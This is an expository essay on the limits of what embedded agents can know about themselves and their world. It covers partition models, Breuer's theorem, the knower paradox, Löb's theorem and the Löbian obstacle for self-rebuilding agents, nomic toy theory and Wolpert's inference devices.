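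The argument therefore does not refute tolerance models. It shows that an agent with an intransitive accessibility relation cannot always identify its own information set. If it could, every accessible world would have the same information set as the actual one:

> If wRv, then R(v) = R(w).

Suppose the agent can always identify its information set, so that R(v) = R(w) whenever wRv. If wRv and vRu, then u is in R(v), which is the same set as R(w), so wRu and the relation is transitive. Someone who defends an intransitive relation must therefore deny that the agent can always identify its information set. They already deny this when they reject introspection, but they still have to explain why the agent cannot do it.

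For Luce's coffee drinker, who cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, Hammond uses worlds that pair a mental state with an amount of sugar, much as Halpern does, instead of applying the inversion. He gets a partition provided that the drinker is aware of his mental state. Hammond thinks the interesting claim about partitions is that there is some suitable set of worlds on which the agent has a partition, even if a modeller has to construct that set artificially. This is much easier to defend than the claim that an agent's knowledge partitions whatever worlds we start with. How useful the easier claim is for describing what the drinker can know about the coffee depends on his awareness of his own mental state.

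### Inexact access to one's own signals

Williamson's explanation is that people's access to how things look to them is inexact. Philosophers disagree about whether perception is like this. Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, reports that Benj Hellie argued that colour perception represents colours inexactly and that this makes indiscriminability intransitive. Pelling thinks Hellie failed to establish the inexactness, but defends intransitivity to some extent with a different argument.

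We can work out what follows for a machine if Williamson is right. Suppose the robot's sensor shows 2, which is possible with 16 to 33 grains, and a vision system reads the display with an error of up to 1. If the vision system outputs 2, the sensor may be showing 1, 2 or 3, so there may be 6 to 43 grains. The robot knows less than if it read its sensor perfectly, but the vision system's output still partitions the worlds. Halpern allowed for this case when he included a misread display among the sources of error.

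A critic can ask how the robot reads the output of its vision system. If another component reads that output inexactly, the range widens again, and the same is true of each further component. If there were infinitely many components and each widened the range by at least a fixed amount, the robot would know nothing about the sugar. This result conflicts with Williamson's position, since he accepts that Magoo knows the tree is not 0 inches tall.

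In a physical robot, the series ends at an internal state that directly controls whether the robot pushes the cup away. No further component has to read that state before the robot acts. The state is a function of the world, so it partitions the worlds. Inexact access to earlier signals therefore produces a coarser record rather than a regress.

Whether a component adds any error depends on how it works. A robot that stores its reading in digital memory adds very little error after the first step. Williamson's proof about the clock does not apply to this robot, because it assumes that all positions are alike, and the robot's sensor does not treat all amounts of sugar alike. Adding a 16th grain makes a reading of 2 possible, but adding a 17th changes nothing.

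Brains and analogue machines are harder to describe, because their internal states can vary continuously. If the record is the exact state, the worlds form a partition, but its cells are finer than any process in the agent can reliably use. If we count two states as different only when some later process reliably responds differently to them, indistinguishability between states may again be intransitive. We could also use the agent's final choice among a few actions as the record, which would give a partition but might leave out most of what the agent has perceived.

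These choices matter when an agent has to act on its own ignorance. Suppose a designer wants the robot to taste again unless it knows that there are at least 16 grains. If the robot stores its reading as a number, it only has to check whether the number is at least 2. If the reading is a voltage and an imprecise circuit checks it, the robot will sometimes taste again even though the voltage guarantees at least 16 grains. In the partition model based on the exact voltage, the robot knows in these cases that there are at least 16 grains, and knows that it knows, but the circuit that controls whether it tastes again does not have this information.

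## What an agent can represent about itself

A robot's exact voltage can carry information that its circuits are too imprecise to use. Because the voltage is a fact about the robot, this imprecision limits what the robot can know about itself as well as about other things, such as its coffee. An embedded agent's state is part of the world it is trying to know, and the agent has only that state to represent the world with.

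### Counting the worlds that a record can separate

Suppose an agent has 3 bits of memory and the rest of its world has 5 bits. Together they have 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The agent's record can take at most 2³ = 8 values, so it sorts the 256 states into at most 8 cells, with an average of at least 32 states each. Better senses or reasoning cannot raise the limit of 8 cells. If the agent needs one of its bits to run its motors and can use only the other two as a record, there are at most 4 cells, with an average of at least 64 states each.

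The bound depends on which worlds the modeller includes. If the agent has reliably copied three of the environment's bits, only 32 joint states remain possible, and each of the 8 cells contains 4 of them. The agent can then know both its own state and most of the environment's from the same three bits. With no more than 8 possible worlds, a 3-bit agent could identify the actual one. A small agent can therefore have complete knowledge of a large world, but only if that world is very regular.

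The example also illustrates Demski and Garrabrant's point that an embedded agent cannot store a full model of its world. A model with a different setting for each of the 256 states takes 8 bits, and the caretaker has 3. This limit on what she can calculate with is separate from the counting bound, which limits what her record can distinguish. Her knowledge can form a partition without a stored model, but she would need one to plan by simulating the whole building, including herself.

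The number of states an agent's memory can take also limits its self-model. The agent's full 3-bit state is trivially a record of itself. But if the agent keeps a separate description of itself in 2 of its bits, that description can distinguish at most 4 of its 8 states. Using the third bit as well would leave no memory for anything else.

### Breuer's theorem

The counting argument works only if the number of states is finite. A needle that can stop anywhere on a dial has infinitely many positions, exactly as many as there are pairs of a needle position and a water level. We can code such a pair as a single number by alternating the digits of its two values. So the number of states does not prevent a needle from recording its own position and the water level together.

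Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This limit does not depend on counting, and it applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, restates the theorem with two maps. The restriction map takes each state of the whole system to the state of the observer within it. The inference map goes the other way, from the observer's state to the states of the whole that are compatible with it. The argument needs three assumptions:

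- The state of the whole system determines the observer's state.
- What the observer can conclude depends only on its own state after the measurement.
- At least two possible states of the whole system contain the observer in the same state.

Under the last assumption, there are two different states of the system in which the observer's own state is the same. The observer therefore reaches the same conclusion in both and cannot tell them apart. This is the argument from records with the added assumption that such a pair exists, and the conclusion depends on that assumption. Mayburov's reason for the assumption, in the classical case, is that the observer is only a part of the system but would have to describe its own state plus the state of everything else.

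The needle that codes two numbers as one does not refute the theorem. If the water could be at another level while the needle stayed where it is, the needle's position would not determine the water level. The code works only if the modeller leaves out every world in which the needle and water don't match, which makes the last assumption false. To avoid the theorem's conclusion in this way, an observer's state would have to match the rest of the system in every detail in every possible world.

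Breuer's result is about present states, but an observer can sometimes know an earlier state completely. Suppose the agent and its environment have three bits each, the agent's bits were all 0 at noon in every possible world, and the agent copied the environment's bits into its own at that time. If noise has since changed the environment, the agent's record still gives the exact state of the whole system at noon, but not its current state.

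Breuer derives from the theorem that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. In Mayburov's example, a detector and then an observer interact with a particle that has two spin states. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the resulting joint state. The observer's own state, described in the standard way, depends only on the sizes of these numbers, so the observer cannot distinguish joint states that differ only in the phase between them. An outside observer could distinguish these states by measuring a joint property of the particle, the detector and the first observer.

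### Self-models made of coarse states

Breuer's theorem allows the observer's record to be its exact physical state, but the parts of a real agent seldom respond to such fine differences between states. Digital memory, for example, responds only to the range a voltage falls in. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) bases a general theory on such coarse stored states. Each is a basin, a set of exact physical states (microstates) that the system stays within despite small disturbances. An agent can maintain only finitely many basins, and each contains many microstates.

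Fagan's first proposition about self-knowledge is that an agent whose self-model uses only these stored states cannot identify its own microstate. The proof is that two microstates in the same basin give the same stored state, and therefore the same self-model. For example, if any voltage below 0.3 volts in a memory cell counts as 0, the self-model cannot distinguish 0.1 volts from 0.2.

A second proposition extends the limit to prediction. Two microstates that now share a basin may later move into different basins, and the agent cannot tell from its stored state which basin it will enter. For example, a robot might choose between two equally good routes with a circuit that amplifies tiny voltage differences, and it could not predict its choice from its stored states. But Fagan's proof assumes that the paths of the two microstates eventually separate across a boundary between basins, which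 engineers design digital computers to prevent. Barring rare errors, all microstates that represent the same memory content lead to the same next content when the inputs are the same, so the stored state and the inputs are enough to predict it. The second proposition therefore holds for some physical agents but not for every agent with coarse memory.

Fagan correctly attributes these limits to coarse-graining rather than to paradoxes of self-reference. Like Breuer's theorem, these limits enlarge the cells of the agent's partition but leave indistinguishability transitive. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, likewise interpret a record that fixes only part of an observer's physical state as partial self-knowledge.

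A robot might monitor itself by measuring its memory voltages with a built-in meter, but it would have to store the readings in other memory cells, which have microstates of their own. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) makes a more general argument about such monitors. A process that extracts meaning from m bits of input needs more than m bits of machinery. For a simple decision tree, the requirement grows as m² log₂ m, which is 192 when m is 8. The process therefore cannot inspect all of its machinery through its own input, so it cannot find out by measurement what it is able to observe. Adding a higher-level monitor does not make the self-model complete, because the same argument applies to that monitor.

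Fields and his co-authors connect this to the computer scientist Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of experiments with limited precision can establish what function a black box computes, since the box might respond differently to the next input. They conclude that self-knowledge is fundamentally confabulatory, meaning that agents make up stories about themselves that they cannot check.

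The conclusion is too strong. Their proof concerns what a process can determine by measuring, but a designer can put a correct self-description in the agent's memory. Writing down the number 192 takes only 8 bits. The agent may be unable to test the description fully, as with the thermometer's error limit, but the description can still be right. Fields and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that having the program would not be enough, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can work out from an arbitrary program what function it computes. But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. A robot may still be able to prove that its own program never opens two valves at once.

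### The knower paradox

An agent that stores its own program and proves things about it can also form sentences about its own knowledge, which creates a problem that more memory would not solve.

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, tried to derive a limit like Breuer's from self-reference. Aerts supposed that an observer can perfectly observe whether its own observations are perfect, then used an inverted state of the observer, in which every "yes" becomes "no", to derive a contradiction like the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). But Aerts treated an observer in the state of testing whether it is imperfect as if it were imperfect, and a perfect observer can run that test too. Breuer's argument reaches the same conclusion without self-reference, so it is the safer basis for the limit.

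For knowledge itself there is a sound argument of this kind, the knower paradox, which the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Consider the sentence "the robot knows that this sentence is false". Call it D, and write Known("¬D") for "the robot knows the sentence ¬D":

> D ↔ Known("¬D")

The contradiction takes five steps:

1. Suppose D is true. Then the robot knows ¬D.
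2. Whatever the robot knows is true, so ¬D is true, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Therefore D is false, and we have proved ¬D.
4. The robot can carry out the same proof, so it knows ¬D.
5. D is true if the robot knows ¬D, so D is true. This contradicts step 3.

Step 2 applies axiom T to a single sentence. Step 4 assumes that the robot knows this instance of T, knows what D means, and knows what follows from the two. The argument uses neither of the introspection axioms, 4 and 5, so replacing the partition with a tolerance relation to avoid them does not remove the paradox.

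### Operators and predicates

The paradox does not arise in the standard model, because the language of epistemic logic contains no sentence like D. In that language, K is an operator that attaches to a sentence as "not" does, so K¬p contains p and is longer than p. If D were the formula K¬D, it would be longer than itself.

A modeller could still try to find an event with the same truth conditions, which in Aumann's terms would be an event D for which D = K(not D). Suppose some world w is in D. Then the agent knows at w that D is false, and since whatever is known is true, w is not in D. So D contains no worlds. But then "not D" is the set of all worlds, which the agent always knows, so D contains every world. The would-be paradox is therefore only a proof that no such event exists.

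Knowledge can instead be a predicate, which applies to the name of a sentence, as "is seven words long" does. This is the natural treatment for an agent that stores sentences as strings of symbols, because the strings are physical objects and the agent can describe them like any others. If the agent can copy, quote and join strings, it can build a version of D from parts:

> "Gives a sentence that the robot knows to be false when it follows its own quotation" gives a sentence that the robot knows to be false when it follows its own quotation.

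Placing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces the sentence D itself. D is therefore true if and only if the robot knows that D is false. Kurt Gödel used a numerical version of this construction, so any agent that can do arithmetic with codes for its sentences can also form D.

A robot can store this string without anything impossible happening. Suppose "the robot knows x" means that x is in the robot's database of sentences. If ¬D is in the database, then D is true, so the database contains a false sentence. If ¬D is not in the database, then ¬D is true and the robot has failed to store a truth. In the second case, the database may contain only truths, but then it lacks either the relevant instance of axiom T or something that follows from what it contains. So a physical agent always violates some premise of the paradox, and its designer can choose which.

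The record-based definition of knowledge gives a different answer for the same robot. The record determines what is in the database, so if ¬D is missing, it is missing in every world with that record, and D is false in all of those worlds. The robot's state therefore carries the information that D is false. The robot knows ¬D in Rosenschein's sense, even though ¬D is not in its database and would be false if it were. This is not a contradiction, because D is about the database and not about the information in the record. The operator K is consistent here because it describes the robot from outside, in a language the robot does not have to use.

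Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the “Measurement” Problem*, raise a similar difficulty for the predicate "I have observed p". They require it to satisfy Alfred Tarski's schema for truth, so that an observer has observed p if and only if p. In a language that includes arithmetic, this leads to the liar paradox. They describe three ways to avoid it: assume that an observer never encounters the problematic sentences, accept that some experiences have no consistent description, or give up the schema. An embedded agent loses very little by giving up the schema, because the schema would require the agent to have observed every truth, and an agent with a 3-bit record has not. The knower paradox is harder to escape because it requires only that what the agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this in one particular case.

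A designer who wants to keep a knowledge predicate can divide it into levels, as Tarski did with truth. Known₀ applies only to sentences that do not mention knowledge, Known₁ applies to those that mention at most Known₀, and so on. D does not fit in this hierarchy because it would need to be on a lower level than itself. But the robot can then never express a claim about all of its knowledge, such as "everything I know is true". Alternatively, the designer can keep a single predicate and not let the robot assume that whatever it knows is true. This is similar to mathematics, where a theory can describe its own proofs but cannot in general prove that they lead only to truths.

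### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Here □φ means that the agent's theory proves φ, where the theory is consistent and includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem states that such a theory proves □φ → φ ("if the theory proves φ, then φ is true") only if it also proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence C that is equivalent to "if the theory proves this sentence, then φ":

> C ↔ (□C → φ)

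1. If the theory proves C, it also proves □C → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If the theory proves C, it also proves that it proves C. In symbols, □C → □□C.
3. Together, these give □C → □φ.
4. Suppose the theory proves □φ → φ. Then it can prove □C → φ from step 3.
5. But □C → φ is equivalent to C, so the theory proves C. It therefore proves □C, and with step 4 it proves φ.

Step 2 is positive introspection for proofs. It holds because checking a proof is a calculation that the theory can carry out, like checking a sum. Negative introspection fails because a consistent theory does not prove that 0 = 1, and yet it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. This follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". Since φ is false, □φ → φ amounts to "the theory does not prove that 0 = 1", and the theory could prove this only if it also proved that 0 = 1. In the partition model, by contrast, an S5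 agent knows every instance of Kp → p.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for agents that rebuild themselves, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a program controls the pump that fills the roof tank, and it acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering whether to install a faster version that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The old program can prove that the new one will take an action b only if the theory proves "b is safe". To conclude that b will be safe, it needs a further step:

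> □(b is safe) → b is safe

Before a program replaces itself with a new version that uses the same theory, it may need to prove that any action the new version proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, the old program can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It therefore cannot approve the new version just because the new version acts only on proofs. It would have to foresee and check each action in advance, which would leave little reason to build a successor that can find new proofs. The program has the same difficulty with its own future decisions, because its future self is also another agent using the same theory.

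Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for agents with bounded resources once the bound is large enough (Critch 2016). The theorem can also help such agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. It is then provable that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, they will both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist, so they cooperate. In earlier schemes, each program checked that the other's code was identical to its own, but Critch's programs can cooperate even if their code is quite different.

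### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way to let an agent trust its successor is to give the successor a weaker theory. If each theory in a series includes the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true, an agent using the fifth theory can approve a successor that uses the fourth, but not one that uses the fifth. Each successor can therefore prove less than the agent that built it, and after a few successors there are no weaker theories left in the series. Logicians can construct endless series in which each theory lets an agent trust a successor that uses the next one, so agents can keep building successors indefinitely. Some of these series allow a different failure, in which each agent proves that it can safely leave a task to its successor and the task never gets done.

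The old program could instead stay in place as a checker. The new version searches for proofs and submits them, and the old one verifies each proof before the pump starts. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the old program proves that b is safe by checking the proof itself and does not need to trust the new version. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it. But the old checker has to approve every action for as long as the system runs, so the system can never replace the checker or adopt better rules of proof. This suits a pump whose designers have settled what counts as safe better than it suits an agent that is supposed to improve its own standards of reasoning.

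Agents can also give up the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can think it 99 per cent likely that its successor's conclusions are true without having proved any of them. Armstrong did not show that these agents would choose successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. An agent can form beliefs about its own reasoning by using logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

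Probable trust gives a weaker guarantee, and the risk accumulates. If each rebuild independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a successor that reasons badly, the chance that a hundred rebuilds all go well is about 37 per cent. To keep that chance above 99 per cent, the risk per rebuild must be no more than about one in ten thousand.

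## What observers made of classical particles can learn

The limits on an agent's knowledge that follow from counting bits, Breuer's theorem and the knower paradox hold whatever the laws of physics are. The laws can add further limits, because an agent has to interact with an object to learn about it, and the interaction may disturb the object. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) introduced nomic toy theory to study such limits. The theory is a simplified classical mechanics in which observers consist of the same kind of particles as the objects they observe. "Nomic" means "concerning laws", and an epistemic horizon is a limit on what an observer can learn. In 2026, Gonda and colleagues extended the theory to many more kinds of observer.

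### Particles, records and ready states

Each particle has a position q and a momentum p, which evolve deterministically. In the smallest version used here, q and p can each be 0, 1 or 2, so a particle has nine possible states. Arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 2. Interactions are linear, meaning each new position or momentum is a sum of fixed multiples of the old ones, possibly plus a constant.

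Interactions must also preserve the Poisson bracket, a number that classical mechanics assigns to any two quantities. For a single particle with position q and momentum p, the bracket of aq + bp with cq + dp is ad − bc. For several particles, we add the brackets for each one. A particle's position therefore has bracket 1 with its own momentum and bracket 0 with anything that belongs to another particle. Two quantities are compatible if their bracket is 0. After an interaction, the new positions and momenta must have the same brackets with one another as the old ones.

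In this theory, an observer's manifest variable is the part of its final state that counts as its record. Gonda and colleagues consider three options: a constant, which carries no information; half of the state, such as the positions of all the observer's particles; and the whole state. The ready state is what the observer can take for granted about the particles it uses for the measurement. It may be unconstrained, half known (for example, the positions are 0 but the momenta could be anything), or fully known.

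Observers can learn about an object in three ways. In retrodiction, the record shows something about the object before the interaction, while in prediction it shows something about the object afterwards. In a repeatable measurement, the record shows something about the earlier state that is still true afterwards, so a second observer who makes the same measurement gets the same result.

### Measuring one particle

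Suppose an observer measures the position of an object with a pointer, a single particle with position Q and momentum P. Fankhauser and colleagues give an interaction that does this:

| Quantity | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's position | q | q | 2, then 2 |
| Object's momentum | p | p − P | 1, then 2 |
| Pointer's position | Q | Q + q | 0, then 2 |
| Pointer's momentum | P | P | 2, then 2 |

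The pointer starts at position 0 with unknown momentum, and its final position is the record. A record of 2 means the object is at position 2, which leaves three of its nine states possible. The measurement is repeatable because the interaction doesn't change the object's position, but it does change the object's momentum by an amount the observer does not know. A similar interaction measures the object's momentum and disturbs its position.

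An observer with two pointers could measure an object's momentum and then its position. Suppose the object starts at position 2 with momentum 1. The first pointer records the momentum, 1, and the pointer's own unknown momentum, say 2, moves the object to position 1. The second pointer records this position, and its unknown momentum, say 1, reduces the object's momentum to 0. From the two records, the observer can work out the object's exact state between the measurements, but not its starting position or its current momentum.

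The observer could correct for the disturbance if it knew the first pointer's momentum. It would need a third pointer to measure that momentum, and the third pointer's own unknown momentum would disturb the first pointer's position. The first pointer would then no longer be reliably at 0, and adding more pointers would only repeat the problem.

### Spekkens' knowledge-balance principle

The physicist Robert Spekkens had already built a theory around a limit of this kind. In 2004, *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* proposed the knowledge-balance principle, under which an observer with maximal knowledge of a system's state still lacks an equal amount of knowledge about it. The simplest system in Spekkens' theory has four possible states. Two yes-or-no questions would identify the state, but an observer can know the answer to only one.

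The aim was to find out how much of quantum theory could come from ignorance about an underlying classical state. Spekkens (2014) writes in *Quasi-quantization* that theories based on such ignorance reproduce some quantum phenomena, including interference, teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state, but not others, such as violations of Bell's inequalities.

Under the more specific 2014 version of the restriction, an observer can know several linear quantities together only if they are all compatible. With two nine-state particles, an observer may know the difference between the positions together with the sum of the momenta, since their bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, but not the sum of the positions together with the sum of the momenta, since their bracket is 2. Either pair is half of the information about the two particles, so the rule "at most half" does not by itself determine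 which half an observer can know.

Spekkens assumed this restriction, whereas Fankhauser and colleagues derived it for one kind of observer. When the record is half of the observer's state and the ready state is half known, the observer can retrodict a set of linear quantities if and only if they are all compatible.

### Twenty-seven cases

Gonda and colleagues worked out the most that an observer can learn in each of the 27 combinations of three kinds of record, three kinds of ready state and three kinds of learning. "Half" means that the observer can learn any set of compatible quantities, and so at most half of the object's variables.

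| Record | Ready state | Retrodiction | Repeatable measurement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Any of the three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half the state | Unconstrained | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half the state | Half known | Half | Half | Half |
| Half the state | Fully known | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Whole state | Unconstrained | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
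| Whole state | Half known | Everything | Half | Everything |
| Whole state | Fully known | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The first row stands for nine cases, so observers can learn nothing in 13 of the 27, half in five and everything in nine.

An observer whose ready state is unconstrained can still learn about an object's past by swapping states with it. If the observer's record is its whole state, the swap gives it a perfect record of the object's earlier state. But the object is now in the observer's old state, which the observer knows nothing about.

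No other interaction would help the observer to predict, as counting the possible states shows. An object and a pointer with nine states each have 81 joint states. If all 81 are possible beforehand, a reversible interaction leaves all 81 possible afterwards, so every final state of the pointer is compatible with every final state of the object. Gonda and colleagues point out that this is true in any theory with reversible laws.

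An observer whose record is only half of its state can still learn everything about the object if its ready state is fully known and it is big enough. It can record the object's position in the position of one pointer and the object's momentum in the position of another, so it needs at least twice as many particles as the object.

### Why a complete record is not enough

In their first paper, Fankhauser and colleagues wrote that an observer with direct access to its whole state could escape the horizon. The later results confirm this for retrodiction and prediction. But by Theorem 3.8 of Gonda and colleagues, an observer with a half-known ready state can learn only compatible quantities through repeatable measurements, even if its record is its whole state.

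The proof compares brackets before and after the interaction. Suppose a repeatable measurement reveals two quantities of the object, f and g.

1. Some quantity G in the observer's final state reveals g. G must equal g plus a combination of ready-state quantities that the observer knows in advance, since an unknown contribution would spoil the inference.
2. Because the measurement is repeatable, the object's final value of f must equal its earlier value plus a combination of ready-state quantities that the observer also knows in advance.
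3. After the interaction, f belongs to the object and G to the observer, so their bracket is 0.
4. Interactions preserve brackets, so this bracket must equal the bracket of the earlier f and g plus the bracket of the two ready-state combinations. In a half-known ready state, all the known quantities are compatible, so the second bracket is 0.
5. The bracket of f and g is therefore 0 as well, which means that they are compatible.

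The argument doesn't depend on the size of the observer's record. But step 4 fails if the ready state is fully known, because the observer then knows both the position and the momentum of each pointer, and these are incompatible.

The theorem restricts the observer less than it may seem to. Google's Gemini suggested an interaction to Gonda and colleagues that gives perfect prediction, and a simple case of it uses two pointers. Both start at position 0, with unknown momenta P₁ and P₂:

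| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | q | q + P₂ |
| Object's momentum | p | p − P₁ |
| First pointer's position | 0 | q + P₂ |
| Second pointer's position | 0 | p |
| Pointers' momenta | P₁ and P₂ | P₁ and P₂ |

If an observer's record is its whole state, the record includes the last three rows. The observer can subtract P₂ from the first pointer's position to get the object's earlier position, and the second pointer's position is the object's earlier momentum. The first pointer's position is also the object's present position, and subtracting P₁ from the second pointer's position gives the object's present momentum. So the observer knows the object's exact state both before and after the interaction. The measurement isn't repeatable, because it disturbs the object and a second observer would find the disturbed state. This is consistent with Theorem 3.8, which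 rules out learning incompatible quantities while leaving them unchanged.

This observer even knows the state of the whole system, including itself. That does not contradict Breuer's theorem, because here each state of the pointers occurs with exactly one state of the object. The half-known ready state leaves only 81 possible joint states, and the two pointers together have 81 states.

### Which partitions are attainable

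The observer's record partitions the worlds, by the argument from records. In nomic toy theory, it also partitions the states of the object, so any two records are compatible with either exactly the same states or no states in common. The noisy thermometer's readings did not partition temperatures in this way.

This is because interactions are linear and each ready-state quantity is either exactly known or completely unknown. Suppose instead that the pointer could start at either 0 or 1. After a position measurement, a record of 1 would mean that the object is at 0 or 1, and a record of 2 would mean that it is at 1 or 2, so the ranges would overlap like those of the thermometer. Gonda and colleagues do not include ready states of this kind, so their results are not evidence that physical observers avoid tolerance relations.

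The results show that physics can restrict which partitions an observer can have. There are 280 ways to divide the nine states of a particle into three cells of three. Only four of these are available to an observer that can learn at most half of the information needed to specify the state. They sort the states by q, by p, by q + p or by q + 2p. On a square grid with q across and p up, these are the columns, the rows and two sets of diagonals that wrap round at the edges. The observer can ignore some of the distinctions in any of these partitions, but cannot combine two of them into a finer one.

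In the standard model, a modeller can give an agent any partition. If an agent could learn either the position or the momentum, the modeller can assume that it learns both. S5 allows this, but the laws of nomic toy theory rule it out for some observers. Two such observers could not avoid the limit by each measuring one quantity and then pooling their records. Like the single observer with two pointers, they would know the object's exact state only during the time between the two measurements.

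### What the observer has to know already

A record of 2 means "the object was at position 2" only if the interaction copied the position and the pointer started in its ready state, 0. Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer knows the interaction and the ready state. They call this knowledge non-empirical and do not require the record to contain it.

What an observer can know about the object depends heavily on what it already knows about the setup. If the pointer had started at 1, an object at position 2 would produce a record of 0, the same record as an object at 0 with a pointer that had started correctly. If the interaction might have copied the momentum instead of the position, a record of 2 would leave five of the object's nine states possible instead of three. An observer with a constant record learns nothing from it, but can still know the object's exact present state by swapping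 the object with a particle whose state it already knows.

Suppose the observer stores this background knowledge in its own particles, using the position of an extra particle to indicate which measurement takes place, 0 for position and 1 for momentum. In this theory the extra particle cannot control the choice. Interactions are linear, so changing its position from 0 to 1 shifts the pointer's final position by the same amount whatever state the object is in, and cannot make the pointer copy the momentum instead of the position. The stored setting would match the actual interaction only if something outside the theory made them match.

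Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022), in *Toys can't play*, proved a related result for agents in Spekkens' theory. If an agent makes a measurement and then prepares another system in a way that depends on the outcome, any two states of knowledge it can prepare must be either identical or completely non-overlapping. The agent therefore cannot prepare "position 0" after one outcome and "momentum 0" after another, because a particle with both position 0 and momentum 0 fits both descriptions.

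The same difficulty undermined the original justification for ready states. Fankhauser and colleagues had argued that an observer could look at its pointer and go ahead only if it was at the right position. Gonda and colleagues now reject this argument. The observer might have to wait a long time, since ten pointers with random positions would all be at 0 only once in 59,049 attempts on average. More seriously, making the interaction depend on the pointer's position can violate the laws of the theory.

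An observer also cannot produce a ready state from particles about which it knows nothing, because no allowed process makes a ready state more informative. Gonda and colleagues conclude that ready states need a justification from outside the theory. For example, the universe may have begun in a low-entropy state, and living things may draw on a reliable source such as sunlight. An observer can then treat its ready state as a working hypothesis, and what it learns is conditional on that hypothesis.

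The two parts of the assumption are not equally secure. If the interaction is the same in every world of the model, the observer knows it in the external sense in which the thermometer "knows" its own error limit. The ready state, however, is a particular fact about some particles and could have been different. If the modeller includes the worlds in which it is different, the ready state becomes unconstrained. The observer can still learn about the past by swapping, but it can no longer know anything about the object's present state.

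The derivation of Spekkens' principle also depends on the ready state. An observer can learn only half of what there is to know about an object because it knows only half of what there is to know about its pointers. Classical mechanics doesn't prevent it from knowing both the position and the momentum of a pointer. Spekkens had made a similar point about theories of light and matter, arguing that a limit on knowledge of one system can hold only if a similar limit applies to whatever interacts with it. Nomic toy theory explains how such a limit passes from one system to another, but not why pointers should be only half known.

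The obstacle to storing the choice of measurement may be specific to the toy theory. Real interactions need not be linear, so a real robot can use a switch to select one of two instruments and store the switch's position along with the reading. It would still have to assume that the switch is connected to the right instruments.

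## Knowledge as the ability to answer questions

An observer in nomic toy theory has to know which measurement took place, but its record need not include that information. Wolpert instead includes the question an agent is answering in the description of the agent. In an example from *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007), a camera films a falling tree but encrypts the video, and the scientist watching it cannot decrypt it. What she sees depends on whether the tree fell, so by the argument from records her state may carry that information. But she could not answer if someone asked her whether the tree fell, so in Wolpert's view she has not observed the fall.

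### Setups and conclusions

The worlds in this theory are complete histories of the universe, and U is the set of histories that the modeller allows. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives how the device starts out, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

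Suppose the caretaker's tank has a monitor with three questions on a dial. She turns the dial at eleven, the monitor examines the tank at noon, and a minute later it displays its answer:

| Question on the dial | Tank empty | Tank half full | Tank full |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it empty?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Is it half full?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Is it full?" | No | No | Yes |

Let Γ be the function that gives the level of the tank in each history. In general, Γ can be any function on U with at least two values. A device weakly infers Γ when it meets the following condition:

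> For every possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, Y = 1 if and only if Γ = γ.

The monitor weakly infers the level because each row of the table gives the right answer whatever the level is. If the monitor instead calculated the noon level from the pump's timetable and displayed its answer at half past eleven, it would be predicting the level rather than observing it. The table would be the same, and the monitor would still weakly infer the level, because the definition of weak inference doesn't mention time. The definition therefore also covers memory, where the question comes after the event.

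Weak inference requires very little. A monitor that answered "no" to all three questions would qualify if, in every history in U, the caretaker asked only about levels that the tank was not at. Weak inference is therefore a poor definition of knowledge, but it is useful for proving impossibility results, because a device that cannot weakly infer something cannot know it in any stronger sense that includes weak inference.

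### No device can infer its own answer

Wolpert first proves that for every device there is some function it cannot infer. One such function is the device's own conclusion, Y.

1. Suppose the device infers Y. Since Y has two values, the device needs one setup for the question "Is Y = 1?" and another for "Is Y = −1?"
2. Let x be the setup for the second question. In every history where X = x, the device must answer 1 if Y = −1, and −1 if Y = 1.
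3. But the device's answer is Y itself, so Y = −Y in every such history.
4. Since x is a possible setup, there is at least one such history. Neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so the supposition is false.

The second question amounts to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Scientific American compares the proof to the liar paradox. It also puts a similar question to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the exact state of the universe and can calculate everything that will happen.

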